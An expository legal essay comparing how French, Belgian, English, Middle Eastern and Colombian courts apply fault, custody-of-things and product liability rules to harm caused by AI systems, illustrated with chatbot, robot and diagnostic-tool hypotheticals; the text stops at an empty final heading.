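# How courts apply old liability rules to harm done by autonomous software

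## General liability clauses and why software strains them

Civil liability law settles who must pay when one person suffers a loss and blames another for it. In a typical dispute involving software, the chatbot on a furniture shop's website tells a customer she has sixty days to return a sofa, but the shop's written terms allow only fourteen. When she asks for her money back on day thirty, the shop refuses.

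Hardly any country has a statute about chatbots' promises, but judges still have to decide disputes over them. In France, for example, Article 4 of the Civil Code forbids judges to refuse a case because the law is silent. The judge starts from the complaint and looks for an existing rule whose conditions match it. If the customer argues that the sixty days became part of the sale, the judge applies contract law; if she argues that the shop carelessly misled her, the rules on fault or negligence apply. Either way, the judge has to settle attribution, which is whether what a program did or said counts as the act or statement of a particular person or company. Here, that means deciding whether the chatbot's statement was the shop's, which doesn't require a definition of AI. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger in a similar dispute.

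### Codes, precedents and how judges stretch them

In civil-law countries such as France, Egypt and Colombia, judges start from a civil code, a single statute that covers most private disputes in general terms. The liability part of a code often rests on a general clause, a short, broadly worded rule such as "whoever by fault causes harm must repair it", and judges decide how it applies. In common-law countries such as England and Singapore, and in most of the United States and Canada, judges made the basic liability rules themselves, and courts find them in earlier judgments.

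Courts in both traditions extend old rules to new facts. Judges applying a code do this by reading its existing words more broadly. French law holds people liable for harm caused by things in their keeping. According to Leduc's *L'I.A et la responsabilité civile* (2025), the French report for a comparative-law conference, the courts have so far rejected every attempt to narrow the word "things". It covers land and movable objects, whether or not they are dangerous and whether or not a person was moving them. The next question of this kind is whether it also covers a program with no physical form.

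Common-law judges reason from one decided case to the next. The standard example is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The drinker sued the maker, with whom she had no contract. The decision established the "neighbour principle", a general duty to take care towards people whom one's carelessness may foreseeably injure. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, also uses this example.

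English lawyers expect the law on AI to develop the same way. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group chaired by a senior judge, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the statement says courts should adapt existing doctrines incrementally, by analogy. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted earlier ones on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

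Sometimes a statute's wording does not cover software. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes liability for defective "goods", and the Taskforce thinks pure software is unlikely to count, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a lawyer who sat on the Taskforce's expert group. The Law Commission plans to review the Act.

### The rules victims use

Fault liability, which requires the victim to prove that the defendant behaved wrongly or carelessly, is the simplest general clause. Under article 1240 of the French Civil Code, the victim must prove a fault, damage, and a causal link between them. A fault is a breach of a rule of conduct. If a statute or regulation sets the rule, the breach alone is enough; otherwise the judge compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. The defendant need not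 have a guilty mind, and French courts can find even a small child at fault. A bank could be at fault, for example, if it fed its credit-scoring program the wrong person's records and an applicant lost a loan as a result. Her loss would be a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. French law in principle compensates such losses as fully as physical injury.

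Custody of things is a form of strict liability, which means the victim does not have to prove fault. France's clause on it dates from 1804. The custodian is the person who has the use, direction and control of a thing, and is liable for harm it does. The victim has to show that the thing caused the damage through some abnormal behaviour or condition. The custodian can then avoid liability only by proving force majeure, an unforeseeable and irresistible outside event, but pays less by proving that the victim's own fault contributed. If a shop's cleaning robot knocks a customer over, the shop pays even if its staff did everything right.

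Negligence is the common law's counterpart to fault, but the claimant must also show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. She must then show that the defendant fell short of reasonable care and that this failure caused her harm. Causation requires that the harm would not have happened "but for" the failure and that it was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected this kind of harm as a possible result. Negligence is easy to show when a clinic misses a child's tumour because it ran the scan through a diagnostic program built only for adults.

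A contract binds only the people who made it, and a claimant must show that the other side breached an obligation under it. French lawyers distinguish promises of a result from promises of diligence. If the other side promised a result, the claimant only has to show that it wasn't delivered. For example, a hotel whose booking program has confirmed a room for Friday is in breach if it doesn't provide one. A doctor or an investment adviser promises only diligence, so the claimant has to prove that they were less diligent than a reasonable person would have been.

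When fault is hard to prove, victims also try strict product liability. They must prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between the two, but not that the producer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public may legitimately expect, so the maker of a robot mower is liable if the mower fails to stop for a child's foot. The European rules date from a 1985 directive. A new directive, which expressly includes software, replaces it for products marketed after 9 December 2026.

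Product liability covers injury to people and damage to their other property, but not pure economic loss or purely moral harm such as a ruined reputation. Those are the harms to expect from software that acts without a physical body, such as a chatbot or a credit-scoring program, so its victims have to rely on the general rules. Because French scholars disagree on whether custody extends to things without a physical form, these victims may be left with fault-based liability, which carries the heaviest burden of proof. Leduc regards this as a real problem, and that seems right.

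### Autonomy

Lawyers mostly test these rules on invented cases, because courts have seen few real ones. Leduc quotes a colleague's 2024 remark that there are hardly any cases yet of damage by AI, and Whittaker still describes English litigation that way in 2026. Predictions about what courts will do therefore deserve some caution.

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) compares traditional software to a vending machine that dispenses a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. A spam filter that learns from examples, by contrast, applies criteria that no programmer wrote. Systems built on neural networks can also give different outputs for the same input. AI agents pursue a goal by taking actions in other systems with little human direction at each step, so their actions can be unpredictable as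 well as their answers.

In negligence, the first difficulty with autonomous software is showing that the harm was foreseeable. The Law Commission imagines a household robot whose makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and tested it extensively without any injuries. It then injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. The robot may have misclassified the child as rubbish, or calculated that the house would stay cleaner without him. The makers argue that no one could have foreseen this. They would probably lose that argument, because a machine moving around a house might foreseeably hurt an infant somehow, and in English law even a very small risk can be foreseeable and the exact mechanism of the harm need not be.

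But the family's negligence claim still fails if the makers took every reasonable precaution, because they then breached no duty. The Commission also asks whether, with AI, unexpected outcomes are always to be expected. If so, every harm is foreseeable, and the foreseeability test no longer distinguishes one case from another.

The same difficulty arises in proving fault by people who use AI. Leduc thinks a French judge might well find no fault in a doctor who followed a wrong diagnosis from a system with an excellent record, since a good practitioner would have followed it too.

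Software also strains strict liability rules, though less obviously. Liability for a thing in one's custody requires that the thing behaved abnormally, and product liability requires a defect. But an AI system can cause harm while working as well as any system of its kind can. Someone who loses money because a well-built forecasting system guessed wrong may be unable to show that it behaved abnormally. Autonomy also fits poorly with the idea of a custodian, who is defined by having direction and control of the thing.

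The people or firms that develop an autonomous system can still be liable, because they may have built its autonomy badly. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in its autonomous mode. That seems the right direction, because the user of such a system has fewer chances to be careless.

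### Opacity

An AI system is opaque when even its makers have difficulty reconstructing why it produced a given output. Opacity doesn't change the definitions of fault and causation, but it makes both much harder to prove. Tracing one result through a neural network would mean following millions of artificial neurons and billions of connections, which Leduc considers impracticable. A rejected loan applicant who suspects bad training data has to show that better data would have changed the decision, and even the bank may not know whether it would have. She will also need an expert, whom she may not be able to afford, and the expert will need technical details that the developer may protect as trade secrets.

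Commentators disagree about how serious this problem is. The Taskforce sees no particular difficulty in applying the "but for" test to AI in general, and where the test fails, it points to existing tools in English law, such as the *Fairchild* exception. In that 2002 case, several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the judges accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. Herbosch similarly notes that courts decide medical malpractice cases even though it is often uncertain whether proper treatment would have saved the patient. On this view, tort law needs targeted repairs rather than a new regime. Some philosophers go further and see a double standard, since nobody can read a human driver's reasons from the driver's brain either.

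The comparison with medicine is a good one, but it does little to help the loan applicant. English courts have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow, and a claimant against a software firm cannot count on it. French judges follow no fixed test of causation and have more freedom, but Leduc thinks only a legal presumption would really help victims. The European Commission has withdrawn the proposal that would have created one for fault claims.

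Software's opacity hurts victims least when they don't have to explain why the software acted as it did. If a firm promised a customer a result, the customer only has to show that the firm didn't deliver it. The shopper knocked over by the robot only has to show that it ran into her, and the shop has to explain why.

### Many hands

A hospital that uses an AI diagnostic tool may be the last in a long chain of parties. One firm collected the data, another trained the general-purpose model, a contractor adapted it for scans, and a software house built the program around it. This makes it harder to apply the duty of care in negligence and to identify the person at fault in fault claims.

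The Law Commission also works through this example. The hospital is the deployer, meaning it uses the system in its own affairs, and it very likely owes its patients a duty of care. But it may have used the tool exactly as intended, in which case it was not careless. The firm that prepared the data may have influenced the result far more, but it is so remote from the patient that a court might find it owed no duty. According to Whittaker, the Taskforce's view is that careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model mostly will not be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. Contracts usually divide the loss among the firms in the chain, but the patient is not a party to those contracts.

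Under French law, anyone whose fault contributed to the damage owes the victim the whole sum and must recover the others' shares afterwards. A patient who can prove one firm's fault can therefore recover everything from that firm. If she knows only that one of four firms must have made the mistake, she gets nothing, because the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, ruled in 2016 that judges may not find a group liable for fault without proof against each member. The result is different under strict liability. If an elderly man owns two defective care robots from different makers and cannot tell which one injured him, the courts presume causation against both, and both makers must pay.

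### Why the law treats AI as a thing

A victim cannot sue an AI system itself, because only persons can owe damages and an AI system is not a person in law. French law classes it as a thing. Since the system cannot commit a fault, the victim has to find fault by a human being or a company. In England, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system as an employer is for an employee's wrongs, because vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer who is a person. However, an employer is liable for an employee who misuses AI at work.

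Whether the law treats a system as a person does not depend on how clever it is. Companies are legal persons, and so, as the Law Commission notes, are temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Legislators could add AI systems to the list, and the European Parliament (2017) briefly considered it. In a resolution on robotics that February, it asked the European Commission to study options including compulsory insurance, compensation funds and, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Robots with this status would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Parliament also noted in the resolution that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human.

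Experts in AI and other fields objected in an open letter that legal personality for robots was ethically and legally inappropriate. In 2019 the Commission's own expert group found it unnecessary because, as CR-online (2019) summarises the finding, existing persons or bodies can and should answer for the harm. The Parliament itself changed course in October 2020. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), passed by 626 votes to 25, instead asked for rules on claims against the operators of AI systems. That proposal has not become law either. Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020), in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, argued that the Parliament was wrong to change course.

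Giving AI systems legal personality would let victims sue the system itself, which would close the gap in the household robot case, where everyone behaved reasonably and nobody pays. But a defendant without assets compensates no one, so someone, presumably the developer or the deployer, would have to fund the system. A court or legislature can make those same people pay directly. If their liability were limited to those funds, the system would also become what the Law Commission calls a "liability shield". Legal personality would also leave open the hardest question, which is what standard of care a judge should apply to the system. Comparing it with a reasonable human professional makes little sense when it is far better than people at some parts of the job and worse at others.

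## France's clause on things in one's custody

The drafters of the French code of 1804 made people liable for damage done by their animals, and by buildings that collapsed through poor maintenance or construction. Just before those two articles, they put a sentence making people liable for their own acts, for the acts of those in their charge, and for "things that one has in one's custody". Belgium inherited the same text. According to Thiry (2024), in *La responsabilité du fait des choses au sens large*, a study of how Belgian law has since replaced it, the drafters meant the words about things only to announce the articles on animals and buildings. Those words, now at the end of the first paragraph of article 1242, make the custodian of almost any object in France strictly liable for the harm it does. Judges built this rule without the legislature, and several Arab codes later adopted versions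 of it.

### From a boiler to a lorry

In the 1890s the boiler of a steam tug exploded and killed a mechanic named Teffaine. A worker's family could then recover only by proving that the employer was at fault, and with industrial machinery they often couldn't. Suing on the employment contract didn't help, because the courts did not yet recognize a contractual duty to keep workers safe. On 16 June 1896 the Cour de cassation held the tug's owner liable under the clause on things in one's custody. The explosion came from a defect in the machine's construction, and the court held that the owner could not escape liability by showing that the manufacturer was at fault or that the defect was hidden.

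The following year two scholars, Raymond Saleilles and Louis Josserand, argued for a general principle along these lines. Delebecque's university course *La responsabilité du fait des choses* describes their idea as liability based on owning the thing, whether or not the owner was at fault. In April 1898 the legislature set up a separate scheme for workplace accidents, so the injured workers for whom judges had stretched the clause soon stopped needing it, but the precedent remained.

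Car accidents brought the issue back to the courts. In April 1925 a company's lorry knocked down and injured a girl, Lise Jand'heur. The appeal court held that the clause did not cover a vehicle under a driver's direction unless the vehicle itself was defective, so she had to prove that the driver was at fault. Road victims now faced the same difficulty as workers had thirty years earlier. On 13 February 1930 the Cour de cassation, with all its chambers sitting together, quashed the decision. It held that the clause applies whether or not a person was moving the thing, and whether or not the thing was defective. The custodian could escape liability only by proving force majeure or some other outside cause for which he was not responsible. It was not enough to prove that he had done nothing wrong, or that the cause of the accident remained unknown.

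A deployer of opaque AI who argues that nobody can reconstruct why the system acted as it did is raising a defence that the court rejected in 1930.

The definition of a custodian comes from Franck, a case decided in December 1941. A thief had taken a doctor's car and killed a postman with it. The court held that the doctor was not the car's custodian when the postman died, because he no longer had the use, direction or control of it.

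The legislature eventually took road accidents out of the clause too. In 1982 the court ruled that a road victim's own carelessness no longer reduced the custodian's liability, and in 1985 the legislature responded with a special statute on traffic accidents, which Leduc expects to cover driverless cars. Defective products got their own liability rules in 1998. Judges extended the clause to each new kind of accident, and the legislature then made separate rules for the most common kinds. Article 1242 still applies to accidents involving things like floors, glass doors, ladders, lawnmowers and squash rackets, and may now apply to AI systems.

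### The test today

The clause applies outside contract, but a shopper who trips over a mat in a supermarket can rely on it. The victim must show damage, a thing that caused it, and a custodian of that thing. In 2007 the Cour de cassation applied the clause even to the floor of a flat.

If the thing was moving and touched the victim, courts presume that it played an active role in causing the damage. If it was still or never touched the victim, the victim must prove that its state, position or behaviour was abnormal. In a 2012 case, a shopper who fell over a low concrete wall in a supermarket car park lost his claim because the wall was in good condition, its white paint stood out against the dark tarmac, and he could have walked round it.

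Around 2000 the Cour de cassation did not always require the thing to be abnormal, and it sometimes held custodians liable merely because someone had walked into their glass wall. In February 2005 it went back to requiring an abnormal thing, though it treated a broken pane as a sign that the glass had been too fragile. The abnormal thing need not have started the accident. A seven-year-old had fallen from the fifth floor of a block of flats and hit his head on the end of a banister, where a missing decorative ball had left a metal rod exposed. In 2023 the court found the exposed rod enough to make the building's co-owners liable.

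Abnormality is much harder to identify in an AI system. Leduc discusses the problem under product liability, but the same problem arises here. Even a well-built system makes mistakes, so one mistake proves little. The victim could try to show that the system's error rate is too high, but she needs a figure to compare it with. The maker may not have published one, some of these systems do work that no human can do, and there is no settled benchmark for comparable systems. Métais (2024), in *Vers une responsabilité civile « présumée » ?*, also expects victims to have difficulty proving abnormality. A gross error is stronger evidence. If an irrigation system receives correct readings from its soil sensors and still floods several fields, Leduc thinks a judge could infer that something is wrong with it.

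The victim must then identify the custodian. Custody depends on actual power over the thing. An owner who hands it over can lose custody, but he keeps it if he can still control how the other person uses the thing. Delebecque's examples are a firm that hires out a car with a driver and a man who briefly hands a loaded gun to an inexperienced minor. In 2020 the Cour de cassation held that an eleven-year-old who used a gun without its owners' permission had not become its custodian, because the owners could have locked it away.

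These cases suggest that a shop that buys and runs a cleaning robot is its custodian. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines is probably the model's custodian too, if a model counts as a thing. If the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer can change or withdraw it at any time, the arrangement looks more like the car with a driver, and the developer may have kept custody.

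Courts apply the defence of force majeure strictly. In 2016 they refused it to the French railways after a passenger was hurt trying to climb back onto a departing train, because the railways saw such behaviour regularly and could have put staff on the platform. The other defence, the victim's own fault, did reduce the damages, since the passenger had contributed to his injury. In 2018, however, the courts accepted that violent attacks on passengers by strangers could be force majeure.

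An AI system's unexpected behaviour should not qualify as an external cause, since it comes from the thing itself. An attack by hackers might qualify. The hackers might also become the custodians, as the thief did in the Franck case, unless the deployer had left the system as badly secured as the gun.

Since November 2010, a custodian can no longer argue in defence that the victim accepted the risk. This could matter for the notices under many chatbots warning that the system makes mistakes, because a user who reads one and carries on has arguably accepted a risk. If she relied on a plainly absurd answer, though, a judge could still reduce her damages for her own fault.

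### Structure and behaviour

Some things are dangerous because of what is inside them, which the person holding them cannot control. If a sealed bottle explodes in a customer's hand, it seems odd to call the customer its custodian. Some French scholars therefore divide custody, so that the manufacturer keeps custody of the thing's structure (its internal make-up) while the owner or user has custody of its behaviour (how it is handled). The Cour de cassation accepted this division in 1975 for a bottle of fizzy water and rejected it in 2003 for cigarettes.

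An AI system looks like a good candidate for dividing custody between structure and behaviour, since its deployer can rarely see inside it. In June 2025 the Paris Court of Appeal published a guidance sheet for practitioners, *Comment réparer les préjudices économiques résultant de l'usage d'un système d'IA ?*, which proposes using the division to share liability between the system's provider and its professional user. Métais describes a different version, in which the hardware maker answers for the physical structure and the software developer for the behaviour, which he equates with the algorithm. Under this version the deployer has no share of the liability, and he adds that it does not help with AI that has no physical body.

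The disagreement arises because structure is harder to separate from use in a neural network than in a bottle, where one can tell a flaw in the glass from careless handling. The network's behaviour comes largely from its training, which is part of its structure, but also from the deployer's instructions and data and from what the user typed. A victim who had to identify which of these went wrong would again face the problem of opacity, which the rule was supposed to spare her.

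A second objection is that French courts do not let victims sue producers under article 1242, for which Leduc cites a ruling of October 2022. A victim who learned that the developer had custody of the structure would usually have to start again under product liability, where she must prove a defect. In practice, dividing custody would mostly serve as a defence for deployers, and it seems a poor way to protect victims.

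### Joint custody after the squash ruling

Perhaps the developer and the deployer could be joint custodians. The Cour de cassation considered joint custody on 27 November 2025, in a case about a squash game. In February 2017 a player had hit a ball into his partner's eye. The injured man sued the player and his insurer, and in 2023 the appeal court in Pau dismissed the claim because the two men were joint custodians of the ball. A joint custodian cannot use the clause against the others, since he would be claiming for damage done by a thing in his own custody.

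The Cour de cassation quashed the decision. It held that the racket was the thing that did the damage, and that the player who hit the ball had sole use, control and direction of the racket. The racket never touched the injured man, yet the court did not ask him to prove that it was abnormal in any way, an issue the defendants hadn't raised. Scattolin (2026), in *L'exclusion de la garde commune dans les sports de raquettes*, calls the switch from ball to racket a subterfuge, and thinks the court wants to limit joint custody because joint custody leaves injured players without compensation. The court had made a similar switch in 2002, after an accident in an improvised game of baseball.

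Courts still recognise joint custody, which lets an injured bystander claim the whole sum from any of the custodians. In 1984 the Cour de cassation treated a group of minors as joint custodians of cigarettes that started a fire after they threw them on the ground. In 2022 the appeal court in Nîmes held that paintball players who had taken part in a common action were joint custodians of the ball that did the damage.

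In these cases everyone held the same powers over the thing at the same time. Scattolin notes that people with different powers over a thing cannot share custody of it. A landlord and a tenant both have rights over a house, but in principle only the tenant has custody. The developer of an AI system trains it, updates it and sets its limits, while the deployer decides what to use it for, connects the system to its own data and can switch it off. Their relationship looks more like that of a landlord and a tenant than that of the paintball players.

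So joint custody between developer and deployer seems unlikely. The squash ruling also supports this, because the court looked for the one person who had mastery of the thing at the moment of the accident. In most cases that will be the deployer. Joint custody would fit two hospitals that run one triage system together and have equal say over it. A patient could then claim full compensation from either hospital.

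Even if a court treated the developer as a custodian, the bar on suing producers under the general liability rules would usually protect it. However, a victim with a purely economic loss could argue that the bar does not apply to her. According to Leduc, product liability displaces the general rules once its own conditions are met, and such a loss does not meet them. She would still have to persuade the court that software is a "thing" under the clause.

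### Is software a thing?

Nobody doubts that a robot is a thing within article 1242, software included. The dispute is about disembodied systems such as chatbots.

Scholars who would include software rely mainly on the courts' steady refusal to narrow the clause, which does not limit "things" to physical ones. In 1930 the court tied liability to custody, regardless of the object's nature. French officials have also classed software as movable property, as a minister did in a 1998 reply to a member of parliament, although the question was about product liability. Belgian scholars who favour the wider reading add that a person can direct, supervise and control a program much as he can a machine.

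Their opponents reply that judges designed the rule for physical objects, as the case law on custody and on the active role of things shows. Courts ask whether the thing was moving, whether it touched the victim and whether it was in an abnormal position, and none of these questions makes much sense for a credit score. Custody is also hard to apply because a program, unlike a racket, may be used by thousands of people at once. If a program's wrong answer is the act of a thing, it is hard to see why a misprint in a guidebook is not, and strict liability for false information would leave few cases to the rules on fault.

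The wider reading, which includes software, seems right on the wording of the clause alone. But every step of the test assumes a physical object, and a judge who applied it to software would have to rework most of those steps. Leduc fairly calls the doubt about whether the clause covers software serious. No French court appears to have decided the point; the Cour de cassation's 2013 ruling on Google's search suggestions rested on press law. The Paris guidance sheet treats article 1242 as a possible basis for claims against the deployer of an AI system and does not mention the objection about physical form, but it warns that there is no settled case law.

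Article 1243 of the Ministry of Justice's March 2017 reform draft and article 1242 of a July 2020 Senate reform bill would exclude software from the rule by expressly limiting it to tangible things. Neither text deals with AI. Both were still only proposals in 2025, so they don't bind judges. A defendant will argue that they restate existing law, but a claimant can answer that nobody would need to add the word "tangible" if the present clause already implied it.

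### Belgium's answer

Belgium has limited its clause to tangible things, a choice that France has put off. Article 6.16, in Book 6 of Belgium's new Civil Code, replaced the old clause in January 2025 and makes the custodian of a "chose corporelle" (tangible thing) liable without fault for damage caused by a defect in it. In the parallel columns of the Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Proposition de loi portant le livre 6 "La responsabilité extracontractuelle"* (2024), the French version repeats the adjective "corporelle", while the Dutch version has only the noun "zaak".

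Thiry explains that the bill of March 2023 had only the word "chose", which in French legal usage can include rights as well as objects, whereas the Dutch "zaak" clearly means a physical thing. Members of parliament added the adjective so that the French and Dutch versions would match. They explained that it excludes debts, securities, information, and software that is not built into an object.

They presented this as existing law, but their support was weak: a 1972 Belgian ruling about a detention centre. The court had refused to treat the centre as a thing because the claimant complained about the running of its services, which depended on people, and not about a defect in the buildings or equipment. Several Belgian scholars doubt that the ruling has any bearing on intangible things in general. Thiry regards the reform as a missed chance to bring the law into line with a digital society.

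For robots, the Belgian rule is in some ways clearer than the French one. It now defines the custodian as whoever has a power of direction and control that is not subordinate to someone else's, and it presumes that this is the owner. Under the earlier case law, the custodian did not have to be exercising that power when the damage happened, so an owner who left a robot to work alone was still its custodian. Nothing in the new definition suggests that this has changed.

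Belgian courts have required a defect since 1904. Article 6.16 now defines a defect as product liability law does, by the safety that people may legitimately expect. The courts also treat an object as defective because of something inside it, such as sand containing broken glass. Article 6.16 does not mention this doctrine, but Thiry thinks it survives. It would suit a machine with sound hardware and bad software.

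### The same mistake by a robot and by a chatbot

Suppose a landscaping firm near Tours uses an AI system to choose treatments for plants. The system mistakes a weedkiller for a fertiliser, and a neighbour loses roses worth €4,000. Nobody can find out why the system made the mistake.

In one version, the system runs a spraying robot that fills its tank with weedkiller while treating a client's lawn, and the spray drifts over the fence onto Paul's roses. Paul sues the firm under article 1242. The robot is a thing, and it can have caused the damage without touching the roses, just as the squash racket injured the player without touching him. A robot that sprays weedkiller on a lawn it is supposed to feed is also behaving abnormally. The firm is the custodian because it owns the robot, sends it out and can stop it. It cannot rely on force majeure, because the error came from its own machine,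 and Paul did nothing wrong. The firm therefore owes him €4,000 even if its staff were careful. It can then try to recover the money from the developer, and will recover all of it if the developer was at fault and the firm was not.

In the other version the firm has no robot, only a free chatbot on its website. Paul asks it which of two products in his shed will feed his roses. It names the weedkiller, and he sprays the roses with it himself. He has no contract with the firm. His claim under article 1242 fails at once if the court decides that a chatbot is not a thing. In Belgium it would certainly fail on that ground.

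If the French court lets Paul continue, he has to prove that the chatbot behaved abnormally, because the only thing that touched the roses was the product he applied himself. The confusion is bad enough that he might succeed. The firm will then say that it never had control of the model, which runs on the developer's servers. If Paul gets past that too, the firm will point to the label on the bottle. A judge who blamed him for a quarter of the loss would award €3,000. If his claim under the custody clause fails, he must prove that the firm was careless in setting up the chatbot, or sue the developer for a defective product. If the chatbot had cost him only money, for instance by giving him the wrong deadline for a gardening grant, he could not use product liability either.

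The limit is harder to defend if the firm puts the same chatbot into a robot that greets visitors at its gate, and the robot gives Paul the same wrong advice through a loudspeaker. The robot is a tangible thing in both France and Belgium, and its software is built in. Defending the limit would then mean arguing that the harm came from the advice and not from the robot's body. A court could accept that, because Paul must still show that the thing itself played an active role. But the court would be separating the software from the machine, which French and Belgian law do not do when a robot sprays weedkiller.

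## Codes that seldom change in Egypt, Lebanon, the Emirates and Colombia

Whether a French victim of a chatbot can use the custody clause may depend on how courts read the word "things". Lebanon, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates took the idea of custody from France, but their drafters added words that matter when the thing is a program. Colombia's clause has a different origin and does not depend on custody. In the 1930s, the country's Supreme Court turned it into a rule about dangerous activities.

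### The words of the four clauses

Lebanon's Code of Obligations and Contracts dates from 1932, when France governed the country under a League of Nations mandate. Louis Josserand, who had argued for custody liability in 1897, revised the draft. Article 131 makes the custodian of "inanimate things, movable or immovable" liable for the damage they cause, even while he is not directing or controlling them. Its examples are a car in motion, an aircraft in flight and a lift in use. The custodian can avoid liability only by proving force majeure or the victim's fault, which is close to what the French Cour de cassation had decided in Lise Jand'heur's case in 1930.

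Egypt's drafters, led by the jurist Abd al-Razzaq al-Sanhuri, chose a narrower rule. Article 178 of the English translation, *Law No. 131 of 1948 Concerning the Issuance of the Civil Code* (1948), covers "things requiring special care" and "mechanical equipment". Whoever is responsible for such things must pay for the harm they cause unless he proves "a foreign cause beyond his control". For harm done by anything else, the victim must prove a wrongful act under article 163, the code's general clause on fault.

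The Emirates' 1985 code followed the Egyptian pattern. Article 316, in the UAE Ministry of Justice (1985) version, applies to whoever is in charge of "a thing whose supervision requires special care", or of a machine. The translation of the final exception is incomplete, but the Arabic exempts harm that nobody could have guarded against.

Colombia's article 2356 is the oldest of the four. It came into the code of 1873 from Andrés Bello's Chilean code. As a general rule, it requires a person to repair any damage "that can be imputed" to his malice or negligence. It gives three examples: someone who fires a gun carelessly, someone who uncovers a ditch or pipe in a street without precautions, and someone who lets a water channel across a road become a hazard. Read plainly, the article imposes fault liability, which article 2341 of the same code already provides for.

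### What the courts have brought under them

On 14 March 1938, in an opinion by Ricardo Hinestrosa Daza, the Colombian Supreme Court reasoned that article 2356 must do more than repeat article 2341, or it would be pointless. Article 2356 requires only that the damage *can be* imputed to negligence, and each of its examples involves a danger that one person creates for others. The court concluded that whoever carries on a dangerous activity must pay for the resulting harm unless he proves an outside cause, such as force majeure or the victim's own fault. Decisions in May 1938 confirmed this reading.

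The court has since applied the rule to activities such as driving, electricity supply, aviation and blasting. In August 2009 it declared this liability strict, and a year later it returned to calling it presumed fault. The label makes little difference to a victim, because under either one a defendant is liable even if he proves that he was careful.

Under the standard test of Egypt's Court of Cassation, a thing needs special care if it is dangerous by nature, or if circumstances have put it in a position or state in which it would ordinarily cause harm. Electric cables are dangerous by nature. An ordinary object can qualify because of where someone has left it, so the requirement is less strict than it looks. The court defines the custodian as the person or company that deliberately and independently exercises actual control over the thing. It presumes that the custodian is at fault, and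 the custodian cannot disprove this.

The defence is very hard to establish. On 17 February 2025 the court overturned the rejection of a compensation claim against a passenger carrier. According to the collection *المبادئ القضائية لمحكمة النقض المصرية (مدني)*, it held that a custodian escapes liability only if the outside cause was impossible to foresee or avert, judged by the standard of the most alert and perceptive person rather than an ordinary one. An Egyptian company whose AI system had harmed someone would struggle to meet this standard, since a very alert person would know that such systems make errors.

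Emirati judges reason in a similar way. Abdou's *Custodian of Autonomous AI Systems in the UAE* (2025) cites a 2016 ruling in which the Abu Dhabi Court of Cassation defined custody much as French courts do, but added that the custodian must exercise his power over the thing for his own benefit. In a 2019 dispute between Sharjah's transport authority and a car dealer, the Federal Supreme Court justified the rule by the principle that whoever benefits from a thing bears its burdens.

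The courts have also dealt with unexplained accidents. Al Tamimi & Company's *Judgment establishing liability of the custodian of things* describes an insurer's claim over damage to several neighbouring properties. The claim failed at all three levels, up to the Federal Supreme Court. The court of first instance stated that when investigators cannot establish the cause, a custodian avoids liability only by proving a cause that he could not have prevented. *The standard of care for special care objects and equipment*, from the same firm, discusses another case, in which an insurer relied on article 316 to claim more than 40 million dirhams after a fire at an oil company's storehouses damaged the warehouses next door.

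A ruling from Jordan, whose code has a similar clause, comes closer to modern technology. An endoscope malfunctioned during an operation and the patient was wounded. According to Lawpedia's *مبدأ قانوني20*, the court cleared the surgeon, who had taken enough care, but held that the lower court should not have dismissed the claim against the other defendants. It said the clause covers only machines and things that need special care, such as explosives, chemicals and wires. A patient injured by an AI-guided surgical robot could make the same argument in Cairo or Dubai.

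Lebanese judges had less to decide, because cars, aircraft and lifts are already in the text.

### The Emirates' new code

The Emirates has replaced its 1985 code with Federal Decree-Law 25 of 2025, which the government issued on 1 October 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *New UAE Civil Transactions Law Updates Requirements for Corporate Practice* confirms that the new code came into force on 1 June 2026. ATB Legal's *New UAE Civil Code* (2026) describes a complete redraft that cut the code from 1,528 articles to 1,422 and renumbered nearly all of them, so old article numbers are almost useless for finding the new rules.

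The custody rule is now article 271. In the English text, *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Promulgating the Civil Transactions Law* (2025), it covers things that "require special care to prevent their harm" and "mechanical machinery", with an exception for "what cannot be prevented". The old Arabic article also included the word "mechanical", but the ministry's translator left it out, so a comparison of the English versions wrongly suggests that the drafters added it. Richard Harding, a construction barrister, warns about this kind of mistake in *New UAE Civil Code* (2026), and finds that most changes from the old Arabic do not appear legally significant.

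The articles around it changed more. The 1985 chapter on things did not define a custodian, but Article 268 now defines one as whoever exercises "actual control" over the thing, "whether personally or through another". It also presumes that the owner is the custodian until someone proves that custody has passed to another person. The Arabic text on the government portal UAE Legislation, *مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لسنة 2025 بإصدار قانون المعاملات المدنية* (2025), likewise refers to actual power over the thing.

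Article 272 could matter for AI agents. Under the old code, a person in danger from a building could demand that its owner take precautions and, if he did nothing, ask the court for permission to take them at the owner's expense. The new article extends this to animals, machinery and things needing special care, and in urgent cases the threatened person can act without waiting for the court. If an AI agent counts as such a thing, somebody whose systems it keeps disrupting could ask a judge for permission to have it stopped, though an outsider might struggle to stop a program running on someone else's servers.

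None of these articles mentions software. The drafters worked in the 2020s, in a country with a national AI strategy, so a defendant will argue that they would have mentioned software if they had wanted to cover it. A claimant can answer that they kept the broad word "things" when they could have narrowed it, as Belgium's parliament did in 2024. Neither argument is strong, since a drafter who copies an old article may not have thought about software.

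### Does a program fit the words?

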